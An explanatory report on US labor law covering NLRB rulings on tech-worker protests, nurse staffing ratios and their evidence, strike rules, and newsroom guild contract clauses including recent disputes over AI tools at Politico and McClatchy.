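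In *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), lawyers in the NLRB's Division of Advice concluded that the dismissals were lawful. They found the protest's indirect link to one workplace demand too weak to make working conditions an objective of the protest. They also rejected the argument that the contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation and eventually its employees' pay. According to the email, attempts to influence an employer's product or the direction of its business fall outside section 7 even if they affect its finances.

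Decker (2026) notes on the labor law blog OnLabor that the email is not binding. It may still be decisive for the people who filed the charge, because courts generally cannot review a decision by the agency's general counsel not to prosecute. Other protests could fare differently. A partner at the law firm McCarter & English, quoted in the firm's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest*, says that such cases depend heavily on their facts and that a board under another administration might disagree.

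The link to working conditions was closer in an earlier case at Amazon. The company fired two tech workers 90 minutes after their climate group invited thousands of colleagues to an online meeting about warehouse workers' concerns. The Division of Advice sided with the two workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fired Techies Who Aided Warehouse Workers, NLRB Memo Says*. Helping other employees with their working conditions clearly counts as "mutual aid."

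Google's dismissals have led to two sets of charges, but the NLRB has not ruled on whether the protests were protected. In 2019 some employees organized against work for US immigration agencies, and late that year the company fired five activists. It accused four of them of violating privacy rules, which they denied. The fifth, Kathryn Spiers, had created a browser notice about the right to organize. NLRB officials at first rejected the claims of three of the five, then reversed themselves in May 2021, as Tech Newsday's *Google ‘arguably violated’ Law By Firing Workers, Says NLRB* reported.

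One of the five, Laurence Berland, settled separately during the trial, according to Fortune's *Google settles employee fired over activism* (2021). CNN's *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing* (2022) reported that the other four settled in March 2022, along with two employees whom Google had allegedly questioned or disciplined. The terms are secret. One docket from the dispute, the NLRB's *Google, LLC and Alphabet Inc., a single employer* (2019), lists the case as closed. Sophie Waldman, one of the fired engineers, told Vice in *Google settles with four engineers over complaint it fired them for organizing* that she wished they could have made Google change its policies.

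The second dispute began on April 16, 2024, when Google employees held sit-ins in New York and California against Project Nimbus, a cloud and AI contract with the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people, and Google fired dozens of employees, saying they had occupied offices and made colleagues feel unsafe, according to HR Dive. In a charge filed with the NLRB, the workers described the protest as "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work," Claims Journal reported. In May 2026, two years after the filing, the NLRB's docket for *Google, LLC* (2024) still listed the case as open and showed no entries after the charge.

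The reasoning in the Microsoft email weakens the Nimbus workers' case, since their main demand also concerned a customer. Their method of protest also weakens it, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that an employer may fire strikers who seize its premises. However, the NLRB sometimes protects short, peaceful stoppages on company property.

### Stopping work

| Action | May the employer fire the participants? | May it replace them permanently? |
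|---|---|---|
| Strike for better pay or conditions | No | Yes |
| Strike against an employer's unfair labor practice | No | No |
| Walkout over abnormally dangerous conditions | No | No |
| Slowdown, or refusal of part of the job | Yes | Yes |
| Strike over a product, with no link to working conditions | Yes | Yes |

The rule on replacing strikers comes from *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), in which the Supreme Court said that an employer could keep replacements when a strike ended. The employer, a telegraph company, had brought operators from other cities to its San Francisco office during a strike, but it broke the law by refusing to take back five strikers because of their union activity. Strikers who lose their places to permanent replacements remain employees and have a claim to suitable openings if they offer to return, though they may wait a long time for one. If the employer's unlawful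 conduct caused or prolonged the strike, it must give the strikers their jobs back even if it has to dismiss the replacements.

The law does not protect employees who stay at work but do only part of their jobs. In a 1983 case, aides at a nursing home continued their other duties but refused to cover a section left short-staffed by an absence, and the NLRB held that the employer could discipline them. The reasoning is that employees may withhold their labor but may not collect pay while setting their own terms. Repeated short strikes over the same demand can lose protection for a similar reason.

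This rule is a serious obstacle for employees who want to refuse only certain work on moral grounds. If Harrow's chemists went on strike for higher pay, the company could not fire them, but if they kept working and refused only the mining company's samples, it probably could. The same probably applies to a "research strike," in which scientists stop some research and continue their other duties. Employees who want to refuse particular work without risking their jobs generally need a right of refusal in their contract.

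Danger to employees is a partial exception. Under section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act (1947), stopping work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at the workplace is not a strike, so a no-strike clause does not forbid it. The Supreme Court held in *Gateway Coal* (1974) that employees need objective evidence of the danger, not just an honest fear. The section does not cover danger to customers or the public.

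Proving such a danger can take decades. Workers at a Tennessee plant that made depleted uranium projectiles walked out in 1981 over radiation and toxic exposure, and the company replaced them. The NLRB ruled in their favor in 1999, but a federal appeals court overturned the decision in 2002.

### Remedies and delays

An employee has six months to file a charge with the NLRB. If its general counsel takes up the case and wins, the board can order the employer to offer the job back and pay lost wages, minus what the employee earned elsewhere. It cannot impose punitive damages, and appeals can last for years, as Michael Duff, a law professor and former NLRB attorney, told Fortune. Back pay may be small for a well-paid engineer who finds another job within a month, so an employer could decide that removing an effective organizer is worth the cost.

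Under President Biden, the NLRB also made employers cover other losses from an unlawful dismissal, such as the cost of health insurance or credit card debt. *NLRB plans mass trashing of pro-worker rules* (Gruenberg, 2026), an article in the left-wing newspaper People's World, reports that the current general counsel, Crystal Carey, has returned to narrower back pay. The agency had withdrawn its guidance on seeking fuller remedies earlier, in February 2025.

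Legal disputes can also delay bargaining. In 2023, an NLRB official certified a union of writers and design analysts employed by Google's contractor Accenture. Google denied that it was also their employer and refused to bargain. The NLRB ruled against Google in April 2026, and only then could the company challenge the election in court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). The NLRB cannot enforce its own orders, so an employer can keep refusing to bargain until a court rules.

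### The NLRB in late 2026

In August 2026 the Senate confirmed two members of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), giving Republicans a majority that could begin to reconsider Biden-era rulings, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*. In October the NLRB website listed four members: James Murphy (chairman), Scott Mayer, James Macy and David Prouty (the only Democrat). The fifth seat was vacant. The new majority overturned a precedent for the first time on September 23, ending tests that gave employees some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

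Protests with mixed aims could be the next to lose protection. In *Home Depot* (2024), the NLRB protected an employee who wore a Black Lives Matter message at work, because the message grew out of complaints about racism in that store. Under that decision, improving working conditions need only be one aim of a protest, even if other aims matter more. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the order in 2025 on other grounds. Carey wants the NLRB to overturn the decision, according to *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026), a post on Labor Relations Update, a blog by management lawyers. If the NLRB does so, employees who combine a demand about a customer with one about their own jobs may have less protection.

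The courts have also become less willing to defer to the NLRB. Decker reports that a D.C. Circuit panel declined to defer to the board's rule on companies that take over unionized workplaces, and that the NLRB asked the full court in September to reconsider. Judges could also reject a broader reading of section 7 by a future Democratic majority on the board.

The NLRB could also stop deciding cases again, as it did for most of 2025, if it fell below three members. California passed a law to let its own labor board take over certain duties when the NLRB cannot perform them, but the NLRB has asked a federal court to block the law permanently, according to Law360's *NLRB Seeks To Permanently Block Calif. Fill-In Law*.

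## Turning patient safety into a working condition: nurses and staffing ratios

A staffing ratio limits how many patients a hospital may assign to one nurse. A ratio of 1:5, for example, allows up to five. The limit regulates nurses' workload as well as patient safety. Because workload is a mandatory subject of bargaining, nurses at a private hospital can strike for a ratio even if they care mainly about their patients.

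### One ward at two ratios

A ward with 30 patients and 12-hour shifts needs five nurses per shift at a ratio of one nurse to six patients, and six at one to five. The sixth nurse raises the average nursing time per patient from 2 hours to 2 hours 24 minutes per shift, which adds 48 minutes a day. The hospital has to fill 730 more shifts a year, or about five full-time jobs. At $643 a shift, the average base pay at one New York hospital unit in 2023, this would cost about $470,000 a year before benefits.

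The wording of the rule matters as well as the number. If one of the six nurses takes a break and the other five cover her patients, each has six patients, so the ward breaks a strict 1:5 rule unless the hospital supplies a relief nurse. The hospital could also comply without hiring anyone, by closing five beds and keeping five nurses for 25 patients. Because some patients need far more care than others, a single number cannot suit a whole hospital. California's limits range from two patients per nurse in intensive care to six on psychiatric wards.

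### The California law

The California Nurses Association, the state's main nurses' union, needed several attempts to get nurse staffing ratios into law. A first bill died in committee in the 1992–93 session, voters rejected a ballot measure in 1996, and Governor Pete Wilson vetoed a later bill (Raja 2023, *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?*). The union argued that hospitals had made care unsafe by cutting nursing staff while patients were getting sicker.

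Assembly Bill 394 passed in 1999, but only after concessions. The original bill set the ratios, but an amendment left them to the state's Department of Health Services. Governor Gray Davis signed the bill on condition that its sponsor give the department at least another year. The ratios took effect in January 2004, more than four years after he signed. General medical and surgical wards started at one nurse to six patients and were due to move to one to five a year later.

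In November 2004 the next governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, tried to use an emergency regulation to postpone the move to 1:5 until 2008. The union sued, and a state judge struck down the postponement in March 2005.

The law set no specific fines for its first 16 years. Nurses could report violations to the state, which issued citations but penalized a hospital only if it had put patients in immediate jeopardy. Even so, just seven of the 212 hospitals in Raja's sample fell short of the required ratio on average in 2006. Raja suggests that hospitals complied because they feared bad publicity. But the law applies at every hour of the day, and an annual average can hide many understaffed shifts. Since 2020, California has been able to fine a hospital $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each later one.

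### Massachusetts and other states

In November 2018 the Massachusetts Nurses Association asked voters to approve limits on the number of patients per nurse in every type of hospital unit. Hospitals campaigned against the measure, warning that it would raise costs and force some of them to cut services. About 70 percent of voters rejected it. The state kept a narrower law that covers only intensive care.

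Other legislatures chose weaker rules. *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2010) reports that 14 states and the District of Columbia had laws or regulations on nurse staffing by September 2009. New Jersey required hospitals to report their staffing, and Oregon regulated how they planned it. In 2023, Oregon put ratios into law. *Policies to Achieve Hospital Nurse Staffing Adequacy*, an article in the journal of the AFT, a union that represents teachers and nurses, names California and Oregon as the two states that have acted on ratio requirements.

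### Enforcing a contract in New York

Nurses in New York City have relied more on contracts. An earlier agreement gave them staffing targets and joint committees with managers, but the committees could not enforce anything, according to Rutgers' *Controversial Settlement Divides New York Nurses*. Diana Torres, a nurse at Mount Sinai West, said the committee would usually have a great meeting and bring everything to management, "and nothing happens."

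In January 2023 about 7,000 nurses at the Mount Sinai and Montefiore hospitals went on strike for three days, mainly over staffing. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), won updated ratios and a staffing committee with equal numbers of nurses and managers, as The Hospitalist (2023) reported. An arbitrator could now order a hospital to pay nurses who had worked short-staffed.

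Nurses first tested the new contract language in Mount Sinai Hospital's intensive care unit for newborns, where each nurse was supposed to care for no more than two babies. The unit had 46 beds and an average of 52 patients. According to National Nurses United's *Mount Sinai RNs blaze trail to better staffing enforcement*, a union account, nurses testified at a hearing in April 2023 that they sometimes cared for four to eight babies at a time. At a second hearing, a manager confirmed that nurses covered their colleagues' patients as well as their own during breaks, which the contract did not allow. The hospital's finance department testified that it had budgeted for temporary nurses but not for the 50 full-time positions it needed to meet the ratios, National Nurses United reported.

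The arbitrator found a "persistent pattern" of violations. The unit had often been short by as many as six nurses, according to *Mount Sinai ordered to pay $127K fine for understaffing NICU* in Becker's Hospital Review. To set the penalty, he multiplied the number of missing nurses by the average base pay of $643 a shift, then subtracted 20 percent to credit the hospital's spending on recruitment and staffing. The penalty was $127,057, according to NYSNA's *Mount Sinai Critical Care Nurses Win Safe Staffing Enforcement Award*. That works out to 247 missing shifts in about three months. About 150 nurses could claim a share, roughly $850 each.

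Under this formula, breaking the contract cost Mount Sinai less than keeping it, so the hospital had no financial reason to hire. It paid 80 percent of the base wages of the nurses it had not hired, and none of their benefits.

Later awards were larger, but shortages continued. In early 2024 nurses won about $2.1 million at three Mount Sinai hospitals within two weeks, according to NYSNA's *Sinai Slammed With More Than $2 Million in Penalties*. Healthcare Brew's *Mount Sinai hospitals hit with $2+ million in understaffing penalties* (2024) counted this as the eighth time arbitrators had ruled against the system. Mount Sinai Morningside had already lost one case over its emergency department in June 2023, and the arbitrator in the second case found no improvement over the previous six months.

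Management at Mount Sinai Hospital blamed short staffing in the cancer unit on nurses who had called in sick, but the arbitrator rejected that excuse. The World Socialist Web Site's *Mount Sinai Health System fined $2 million for persistent understaffing* (2024) argued that the contract had "institutionalized understaffing" by putting a price on it. The criticism has some merit, although under the old committees the same shortages would have cost the hospitals nothing.

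Enforcement can also be slow. At a NewYork-Presbyterian children's hospital, nurses in one intensive care unit recorded staffing from January 2023 to May 2024. In early 2026 an arbitrator found 614 violations and awarded the nurses $399,829, about $650 per violation, according to NYC CLC's *NewYork-Presbyterian Slammed With Almost $400K in Financial Remedies to RNs*, a statement by the city's union federation. amNY's *NURSES STRIKE* reported that the hospital is appealing in federal court.

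By the time of that award, the nurses were in the sixth week of another strike. Their contracts had expired at the end of 2025, and nurses had walked out at Mount Sinai, Montefiore and NewYork-Presbyterian. The strike became the longest by nurses in the city's history and ended with further staffing reforms, according to Medical Daily's *New York City's Nurses Just Finished the Longest Strike in City History* (2026). Nurses who already had ratios and an arbitrator still had to strike over staffing three years later.

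### Whether ratios protect patients

Aiken and colleagues surveyed 22,336 hospital nurses in 2006 in California and in two states without ratio laws, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Nurses on medical and surgical wards had an average of 4.8 patients in California, 6.8 in New Jersey and 6.5 in Pennsylvania. They linked these workloads to the records of 1.1 million surgical patients, adjusting for patients' health and the type of hospital. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with higher odds of dying in the hospital within 30 days, by 13 percent in California, 10 percent in New Jersey and 6 percent in Pennsylvania. They estimated that with California's workloads, New Jersey would have had 13.9 percent fewer surgical deaths (222 out of 1,598) and Pennsylvania 10.6 percent fewer (264 out of 2,479).

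These figures come from a single point in time, so they cannot show that the nurses made the difference. A hospital that employs more nurses may also have better equipment and better managers. Hospitals also assign more nurses to patients who are more likely to die, which can make the benefit of extra nurses look smaller than it is.

*The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2012) gets around this problem by following the same California hospitals before and after the law. If ratios save lives, the hospitals that had to add nurses should have improved more than those that already complied. The working-paper version, *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (2010), gives the averages for each group. "Failure to rescue" means death after a complication such as pneumonia or sepsis.

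| California hospitals, by staffing before the law | Patients per nurse, 2000–02 | Patients per nurse, 2005–06 | Failure to rescue, 2000–02 | Failure to rescue, 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst staffed (53 hospitals) | 7.1 | 4.7 | 17.7% | 15.5% |
| Best staffed (51 hospitals) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The worst-staffed hospitals added many nurses, and fewer of their patients died after complications. But the best-staffed hospitals improved at least as much without adding any. Cook and colleagues also found no significant effect in a fuller statistical analysis, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

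Raja's later study of the same law helps explain the disagreement. At hospitals that had been below the required ratio, nursing time rose by 58 minutes per patient per day. Heart attack patients went home 5 percent sooner and were no more likely to return within 30 days, which suggests that they recovered faster. The effect was small in the first year and grew over the next few, but Cook and colleagues' data stopped in 2006. Raja found no change in deaths. One likely reason is that most deaths occur in intensive care, where California had required ratios since the 1970s.

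The two sides also measured staffing differently. Aiken and colleagues asked nurses how many patients they had on their last shift. Cook and colleagues used hours from hospitals' financial reports, which include time nurses spend on teaching and administration. This less exact measure makes a real effect harder to detect.

The best evidence that ratios save lives comes from Queensland, Australia. In 2016 the state set limits of four patients per nurse by day and seven at night in selected hospitals. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of those hospitals with 28 others, before the change and two years after. The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11 percent in the hospitals with ratios and did not change significantly in the others. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice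 what the extra nurses cost.

This design is stronger than Aiken and colleagues' earlier one because it tracks changes and has a comparison group. But the state did not assign hospitals to the policy at random. The researchers also measured only once before the policy took effect, so they could not tell whether the two groups were already diverging. The state health department, which ran the policy, helped pay for the study.

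There is strong evidence that ratio laws increase staffing, and they probably improve care. Their effect on deaths is less certain and may depend on which wards had too few nurses beforehand. A union that promises a 14 percent fall in deaths claims more than the research supports.

### Money and flexibility

Hospitals object first to the cost. Raja found that in California the wage bill per patient day rose by 9 percent on the affected wards. Hospitals also cut an average of 16 beds, or 14 percent. Many beds had been empty, so most hospitals could still fit their usual patients, but they had less room for a surge. Hospitals also saved some money on other staff. About a third of the California nurses in Aiken and colleagues' survey reported less use of unlicensed aides, and 27 percent reported less support from staff such as cleaners and clerks.

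The second objection is that a fixed number ignores differences between patients. Mount Sinai made this argument after the newborn-unit award, saying that babies in intensive care always had one nurse for every one or two patients, while those who needed less care had one for every three or four, Becker's Hospital Review reported. A contract can partly meet this objection by setting different limits for different levels of care, but the two sides may then argue over how sick each patient is. A ratio can also be too lenient, because a nurse with five very sick patients may be overloaded even when the hospital complies. *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools*, a 2020 review, considers it very unlikely that low staffing does no harm, but notes that hospitals must still identify patients who need more than the minimum staffing.

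### Deaths during strikes

A strike for patient safety can harm patients. Partly for this reason, Congress kept nonprofit hospitals outside federal bargaining law until 1974, and it still requires health care unions to give 10 days' notice before striking. In *Do Strikes Kill?*, Gruber and Kleiner (2012) studied nurses' strikes in New York State over two decades. They compared patients admitted during a strike with patients at the same hospital at other times and with patients at other hospitals in the region. In-hospital deaths were 18.3 percent higher and readmissions within 30 days were 5.7 percent higher among patients admitted during a strike.

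In the working paper, which covered 50 strikes and put the rise in deaths slightly higher, Gruber and Kleiner estimated that the strikes led to 138 additional deaths among 38,228 patients admitted. Hospitals that hired replacement nurses did no better. Gruber and Kleiner found no sign that deaths rose because hospitals had sicker patients during the strikes. They counted only deaths in the hospital within 10 days of admission, so some of these patients might have died soon afterward anyway.

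Most of these strikes were about pay, but a patient faces the same danger whatever the nurses are demanding. The strikes added about 0.36 deaths per 100 admissions to a normal rate of 1.86. If a strike won a staffing ratio that cut the normal rate by 5 percent, the ratio would prevent about 0.09 deaths per 100 admissions. By a rough calculation that assumes steady admissions, the hospital would need about four days under the ratio to offset each day of the strike, or about 11 weeks for a strike of 19 days, the median in the study. If the ratio did not reduce deaths, or the hospital ignored it, the added deaths would never be offset. Even if the ratio did reduce deaths, it would benefit later patients, not those the strike put at risk.

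That gives nurses a reason to use the notice period to move patients and to treat a strike as a last resort. It also gives managers a reason to settle, since they know the same risks and control the staffing budget.

### Unionized and other hospitals

Gruber and Kleiner noted that a full account would also have to include any lasting benefits of unions, which several studies have looked for in California. *Do Unionized Registered Nurses Reduce AMI Mortality?* reports that hospitals with unionized nurses had 5.5 percent fewer deaths among heart attack patients than nonunion hospitals, after adjusting for differences in patients and hospitals.

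Dube, Kaplan and Thompson (2016), in *Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes*, compared hospitals where nurses voted for a union between 1996 and 2005 with hospitals where they voted against one. Patients did better at the hospitals that unionized on 12 of 13 outcomes that nursing might affect. They also found that nurses were more likely to try to unionize where care was getting worse. A simple comparison of union and nonunion hospitals can therefore make unions seem to have caused problems that were there before them.

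This weakens the opposing finding in the Washington Examiner's *Hospitals with staff represented by major liberal union had worse patient outcomes* that California hospitals represented by the Service Employees International Union scored worse on federal quality ratings than nonunion hospitals and hospitals with other unions. The gap may reflect which hospitals that union represents. None of these studies isolates the effect of staffing clauses, because a union can also change pay, turnover and whether nurses feel safe reporting mistakes.

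### Contract, statute or ballot

| Route | Main strength | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Nurses can record each breach and take it to an arbitrator | It covers one employer, may take a strike to win, and may set penalties too low to change staffing |
| Statute | It covers nonunion hospitals too and does not expire with a contract | Legislators can weaken it, governors can delay it, and regulators may have no power to fine |
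| Ballot measure | It bypasses a hostile legislature or governor | Voters must accept or reject a fixed text, and opponents can outspend the union |

A contract works best where nurses are well organized and hard to replace, which leaves out patients at most nonunion hospitals. It also makes nurses do the enforcement, and they have to document shortages during the shifts when they have the least time. After one of the Mount Sinai awards, NYSNA's executive director, Pat Kane, said that nurses should not be solely responsible for holding hospitals accountable.

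A statute shifts that work to the state, but the union has to defend the law for years after it passes, as the California nurses did in court. A ballot measure needs the broadest support, including from patients and taxpayers who may fear higher costs or closed units. It also rules out the kind of bargaining that saved California's law, whose sponsors gave up fixed numbers and an early start date to get the governor to sign it.

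## Protecting professional judgment by contract: newsroom guilds

Journalists' concern for readers is harder to express as a number than nurses' concern for patients, because a reporter who objects to a story may dislike its wording, its evidence or the editor's reason for wanting it. Journalists' unions, often called guilds, have bargained for terms that let a reporter step back from a piece of work but leave the newspaper free to publish it. The largest of these unions is the NewsGuild, part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA). Most journalists have no such terms. CJR, a magazine about the press, cites a 2022 survey in which only about one in six journalists at US news outlets belonged to a union.

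### Clauses on bylines, falsehood and advertising

A byline names a story's author. Law Insider's *Common use of Bylines Clause in Contracts*, a page in an online contract library, reproduces a clause that reads, "An employee's byline or credit line shall not be used over the employee's protest." If the reporter protests, the editor must remove her name but can still run the story.

The scope of the right depends on the contract's wording. The same contract adds that the protest "may be for journalistic reasons only." A clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Professional Integrity Clause in Contracts* bars employees from withholding bylines continually or as a group protest. In another contract on Law Insider, the publisher is "the sole judge" of whether a byline appears, and a reporter can only make a written request beforehand.

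Publishers have a reason to restrict employees from withholding bylines as a group, because employees lose no pay in a byline strike. In December 2001, staff at the Montreal Gazette tried to withhold their bylines for two days after its owner, CanWest Global, moved to run identical "national editorials" in more than a dozen papers. A Quebec arbitrator later ruled that the employees had an absolute right to control their bylines, according to CWA's *Montreal Guild Wins Byline Fight*, but this right did not extend to the editorials.

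Some contracts also require editors to consult reporters. Under a clause that appears in three contracts on Law Insider, editors must show the reporter substantive changes before publication if time permits, and must make every reasonable effort to consult her before printing a correction.

A stronger clause limits what a reporter can be required to write. The contract that limits byline protests to journalistic reasons also bars the company from requiring work that would "distort any facts" or create an impression "which the employee knows to be false." Arbitrators generally expect employees to carry out an order first and file a grievance later, unless the order is dangerous or unlawful. A reporter with this clause can refuse at once, even if an editor insists. If the paper disciplines her, an arbitrator decides whether the clause covered her refusal.

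The word "knows" makes the protection narrow, since a reporter who merely thinks a story is slanted still has to write it. Barwis surveyed publishers with NewsGuild contracts and a sample of the union's members. Both groups agreed that nobody should have to distort facts, but employees were keener than publishers to write newsroom rights into contracts.

Other clauses keep advertisers and business managers out of news decisions, for example by barring the company from assigning reporters to write advertisements. In 2016 the contract at Gawker Media, an online publisher, let the company remove a published story only by a majority vote of its executive editor, chief executive and top lawyer, unless the law required removal. That September, soon after the broadcaster Univision bought the sites, two executives outvoted the editor, who held the newsroom's only vote, and deleted six posts that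 had led to lawsuits.

### Clauses on artificial intelligence

Politico's first union contract, signed in 2024, requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Any AI that Politico uses in newsgathering must also meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight.

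Nieman Lab reports that AI-generated content at Ziff Davis, which owns PCMag and Mashable, must have a clear label and the "editorial review of human beings with editing responsibilities." According to a CWA (2026) case study, the guild there prepared for negotiations by sending members links about AI-written articles with fake bylines at other outlets.

| Clause | What triggers it | Who decides | Usual remedy |
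|---|---|---|---|
| Byline | The reporter objects to the use of her name | The reporter, or the publisher in weak versions | The name comes off and the story can still run |
| No distortion | An editor orders work that the reporter knows to be false | The reporter at first, then an arbitrator | The employer withdraws any discipline and restores lost pay |
| Separation from business | Business managers try to direct or remove coverage | Editors, or a vote that includes them | The company must follow the agreed procedure |
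| AI notice | The company plans a tool that would change jobs | The company, after notice and bargaining | An arbitrator can order the company to bargain |
| Human oversight | The company publishes AI output that nobody has reviewed | An arbitrator, if the company denies a breach | The company must add review or withdraw the tool |

### Ethics codes and the "core purposes" test

A US guild can strike for these clauses only if they count as working conditions, over which an employer must bargain. The leading cases arose when publishers imposed ethics rules on their staff. In *Capital Times* (1976), the NLRB decided that a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, could adopt an ethics code without bargaining over its contents but had to bargain over the penalties for breaking it.

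The NLRB applied the same reasoning to the Pottstown Mercury, near Philadelphia. In April 1974 the Mercury's publisher, citing Watergate as one reason, posted an ethics code and enclosed a copy with every paycheck. The code banned gifts and told employees to avoid second jobs, political activity and community service that might compromise the paper. The guild asked to bargain, and the publisher refused.

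In *Newspaper Guild of Greater Philadelphia, Local 10 v. National Labor Relations Board* (1980), Judge Greene agreed on appeal that editorial integrity "lies at the core of publishing control," so a newspaper could set some rules without bargaining. But he could not see how anyone could bargain over a penalty without bargaining over the rule behind it, and he told the NLRB to judge each rule together with its penalty. He distinguished a gift meant to influence coverage from a baseball ticket that a team hands out widely, and public relations work for a major advertiser from service in a community organization.

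The NLRB set out its new test in Dotson, Johansen and Stephens (1987), *Peerless Publications, Inc. (Pottstown Mercury)*. The Board presumes that an employer must bargain over conduct rules that carry penalties. A newspaper can overcome this presumption only if the rule's subject concerns "protection of the core purposes of the enterprise" and the rule is narrow, clear and limited to the employees it needs to cover.

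The Mercury had to withdraw its code thirteen years after posting it, though it could write a narrower one. The code covered maintenance workers as well as reporters and regulated people's private lives. Anyone who disagreed with it had to explain themselves directly to the employer, which bypassed the union. The code also allowed "no excuse for inaccuracies" while requiring prompt corrections, so an employee who admitted a mistake might lose her job for it.

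Other employers have had little success with this exception. In *Virginia Mason Medical Center*, a hospital argued before the NLRB that its flu-prevention policy, which required unvaccinated nurses to wear masks, served the hospital's core purpose. The NLRB disagreed and confined *Peerless* largely to the "unique context of the newspaper industry," according to Littler. Outside journalism, therefore, a union can usually insist on bargaining before an employer adopts ethics rules under which its members could lose their jobs.

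### When employees demand control of the product

While the Mercury's staff wanted a say over rules for their own conduct, journalists at the Santa Barbara News-Press wanted to limit what their publisher could do. The paper's owner, Wendy McCaw, thought reporters were putting their opinions into the news, while employees thought she and her co-publisher were interfering with it. In 2006 the publishers limited coverage of an editor's drunk-driving case and reprimanded four journalists for printing an actor's home address. More than a dozen employees resigned after management banned leaks to other news organizations.

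In July the remaining staff demanded that the publishers keep the paper's opinion and business operations clearly apart from its reporting. They also sought union recognition and a contract on pay and conditions. They urged readers to cancel their subscriptions, and in September they voted for a union. During the dispute the paper fired nine union supporters, six of them for joining a protest where employees hung "Cancel Your Newspaper Today" banners from a highway footbridge.

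The NLRB ruled that the dismissals were illegal. It reasoned that the publishers' interference affected how reporters did their daily work, so the protest concerned their interests as employees. Judge Williams, writing for a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel in *Ampersand Publishing, LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* (2012), rejected that reasoning. He wrote that the First Amendment gives the publisher control of a newspaper's content, and that the government may not penalize a publisher for resisting employees who want some of that control. He added that, for any employer, the quality of a product is management's business and not a working condition.

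The court threw out the NLRB's entire order, including findings that managers had questioned employees about the union and spied on its activities. The NLRB had concluded that the paper's stated reasons for the dismissals were pretexts for punishing union supporters. The court replied that because the union had organized partly to limit editorial control, nobody could separate the paper's hostility to the union from its defense of that control. The journalists had also demanded a contract on pay, but Judge Williams wrote that employees could not protect an unprotected goal by "tossing a wage claim in."

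The NLRB's later *Home Depot* decision gives more protection to protests with mixed aims. But an employer can appeal any NLRB order to the D.C. Circuit, where *Ampersand* is a precedent. Employees who want protection therefore have good reason to make sincere concerns about their own working conditions the main focus of a protest.

The NLRB's argument was stronger for some demands than for others. Reporters testified that the publishers' policies hurt their credibility with sources, which made their jobs harder. A byline clause addresses that problem directly, because the name belongs to the reporter, and the publisher keeps control of the story. A wall between news and opinion limits the publisher much more. *Ampersand* limits the government's power to penalize an unwilling publisher, but it does not stop a publisher from agreeing to such a wall or a guild from enforcing the signed agreement.

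### The Politico arbitration

A dispute soon tested Politico's AI clause. During the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate, the company posted AI-written "Live Summaries" prominently on its homepage without human editing. It also offered paying subscribers Report-Builder, a tool that generated 500-word policy reports citing journalists' work. The guild filed grievances in August 2024, arguing that Politico had given it neither notice nor a chance to bargain. Politico answered that tools from its technology and business side fell outside the journalists' contract, according to *AI in Court*, an article from the socialist group Boston DSA.

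In November 2025 the arbitrator ruled for the guild on both products. According to the NewsGuild, he found that the summaries contained factual errors that Politico had not corrected, and that the reports contained "glaring errors" and had no editorial review. He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output" where accuracy and accountability are the baseline.

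The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports that in May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive the summaries. Employees had removed two products from the market, although US law would probably not have let them strike over either product's quality alone. They could get the products removed because Politico had already agreed to limits that an outsider could apply. The arbitrator could check whether the company had given 60 days' notice and whether an editor had read the text, and compare the results with Politico's stylebook.

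Enforcement can also be slow. The guild won long after the convention and the debate were over, and the remedy came 21 months after the grievances. The NewsGuild called the ruling an important precedent for the whole industry. Other guilds can cite it, but an arbitrator's award binds only the parties to that contract, so they still need similar language in their own.

### Disputes over AI in 2026

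McClatchy, which owns the Miami Herald and the Sacramento Bee, uses a tool based on Anthropic's AI model Claude to repackage reporters' stories for different audiences. Phillips's *AI, meet CBA* quotes an account of a Tacoma reporter who found a colleague's article about a dog in a motorcycle sidecar republished in choppy prose, without the original byline. According to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026), several guilds have filed grievances arguing that their contracts entitled them to advance notice of the tool.

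Stories made with the same tool carry different bylines at different papers. In Sacramento, where a contract with AI provisions took effect this year, reporters withhold their names from the repackaged stories, which credit an editor and "AI assistance" instead. At McClatchy's nonunion Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, the stories name the reporter. A McClatchy executive said the company would use reporters' names wherever a union contract did not forbid it. The clause has protected the Sacramento reporters' names, but the paper still uses the tool. Reporters at the Idaho Statesman fear that refusing a byline will lower the page views that managers track.

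In October, journalists at the Akron Beacon Journal and a nearby Ohio paper demanded that their employer remove their names from stories involving a USA Today Co. AI tool, according to NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026).

AI clauses have spread quickly in newsroom contracts. An earlier count reported by the Free Speech Center found them in 57 of 283 NewsGuild contracts, and by July 2026 the union's president put the number at 85 to 90, according to Axios. At the Seattle Times, management has agreed that AI will not interview sources or write stories. Kaste (2026), in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI*, reports that the two sides still disagree over a guarantee that AI will not replace any newsroom jobs.

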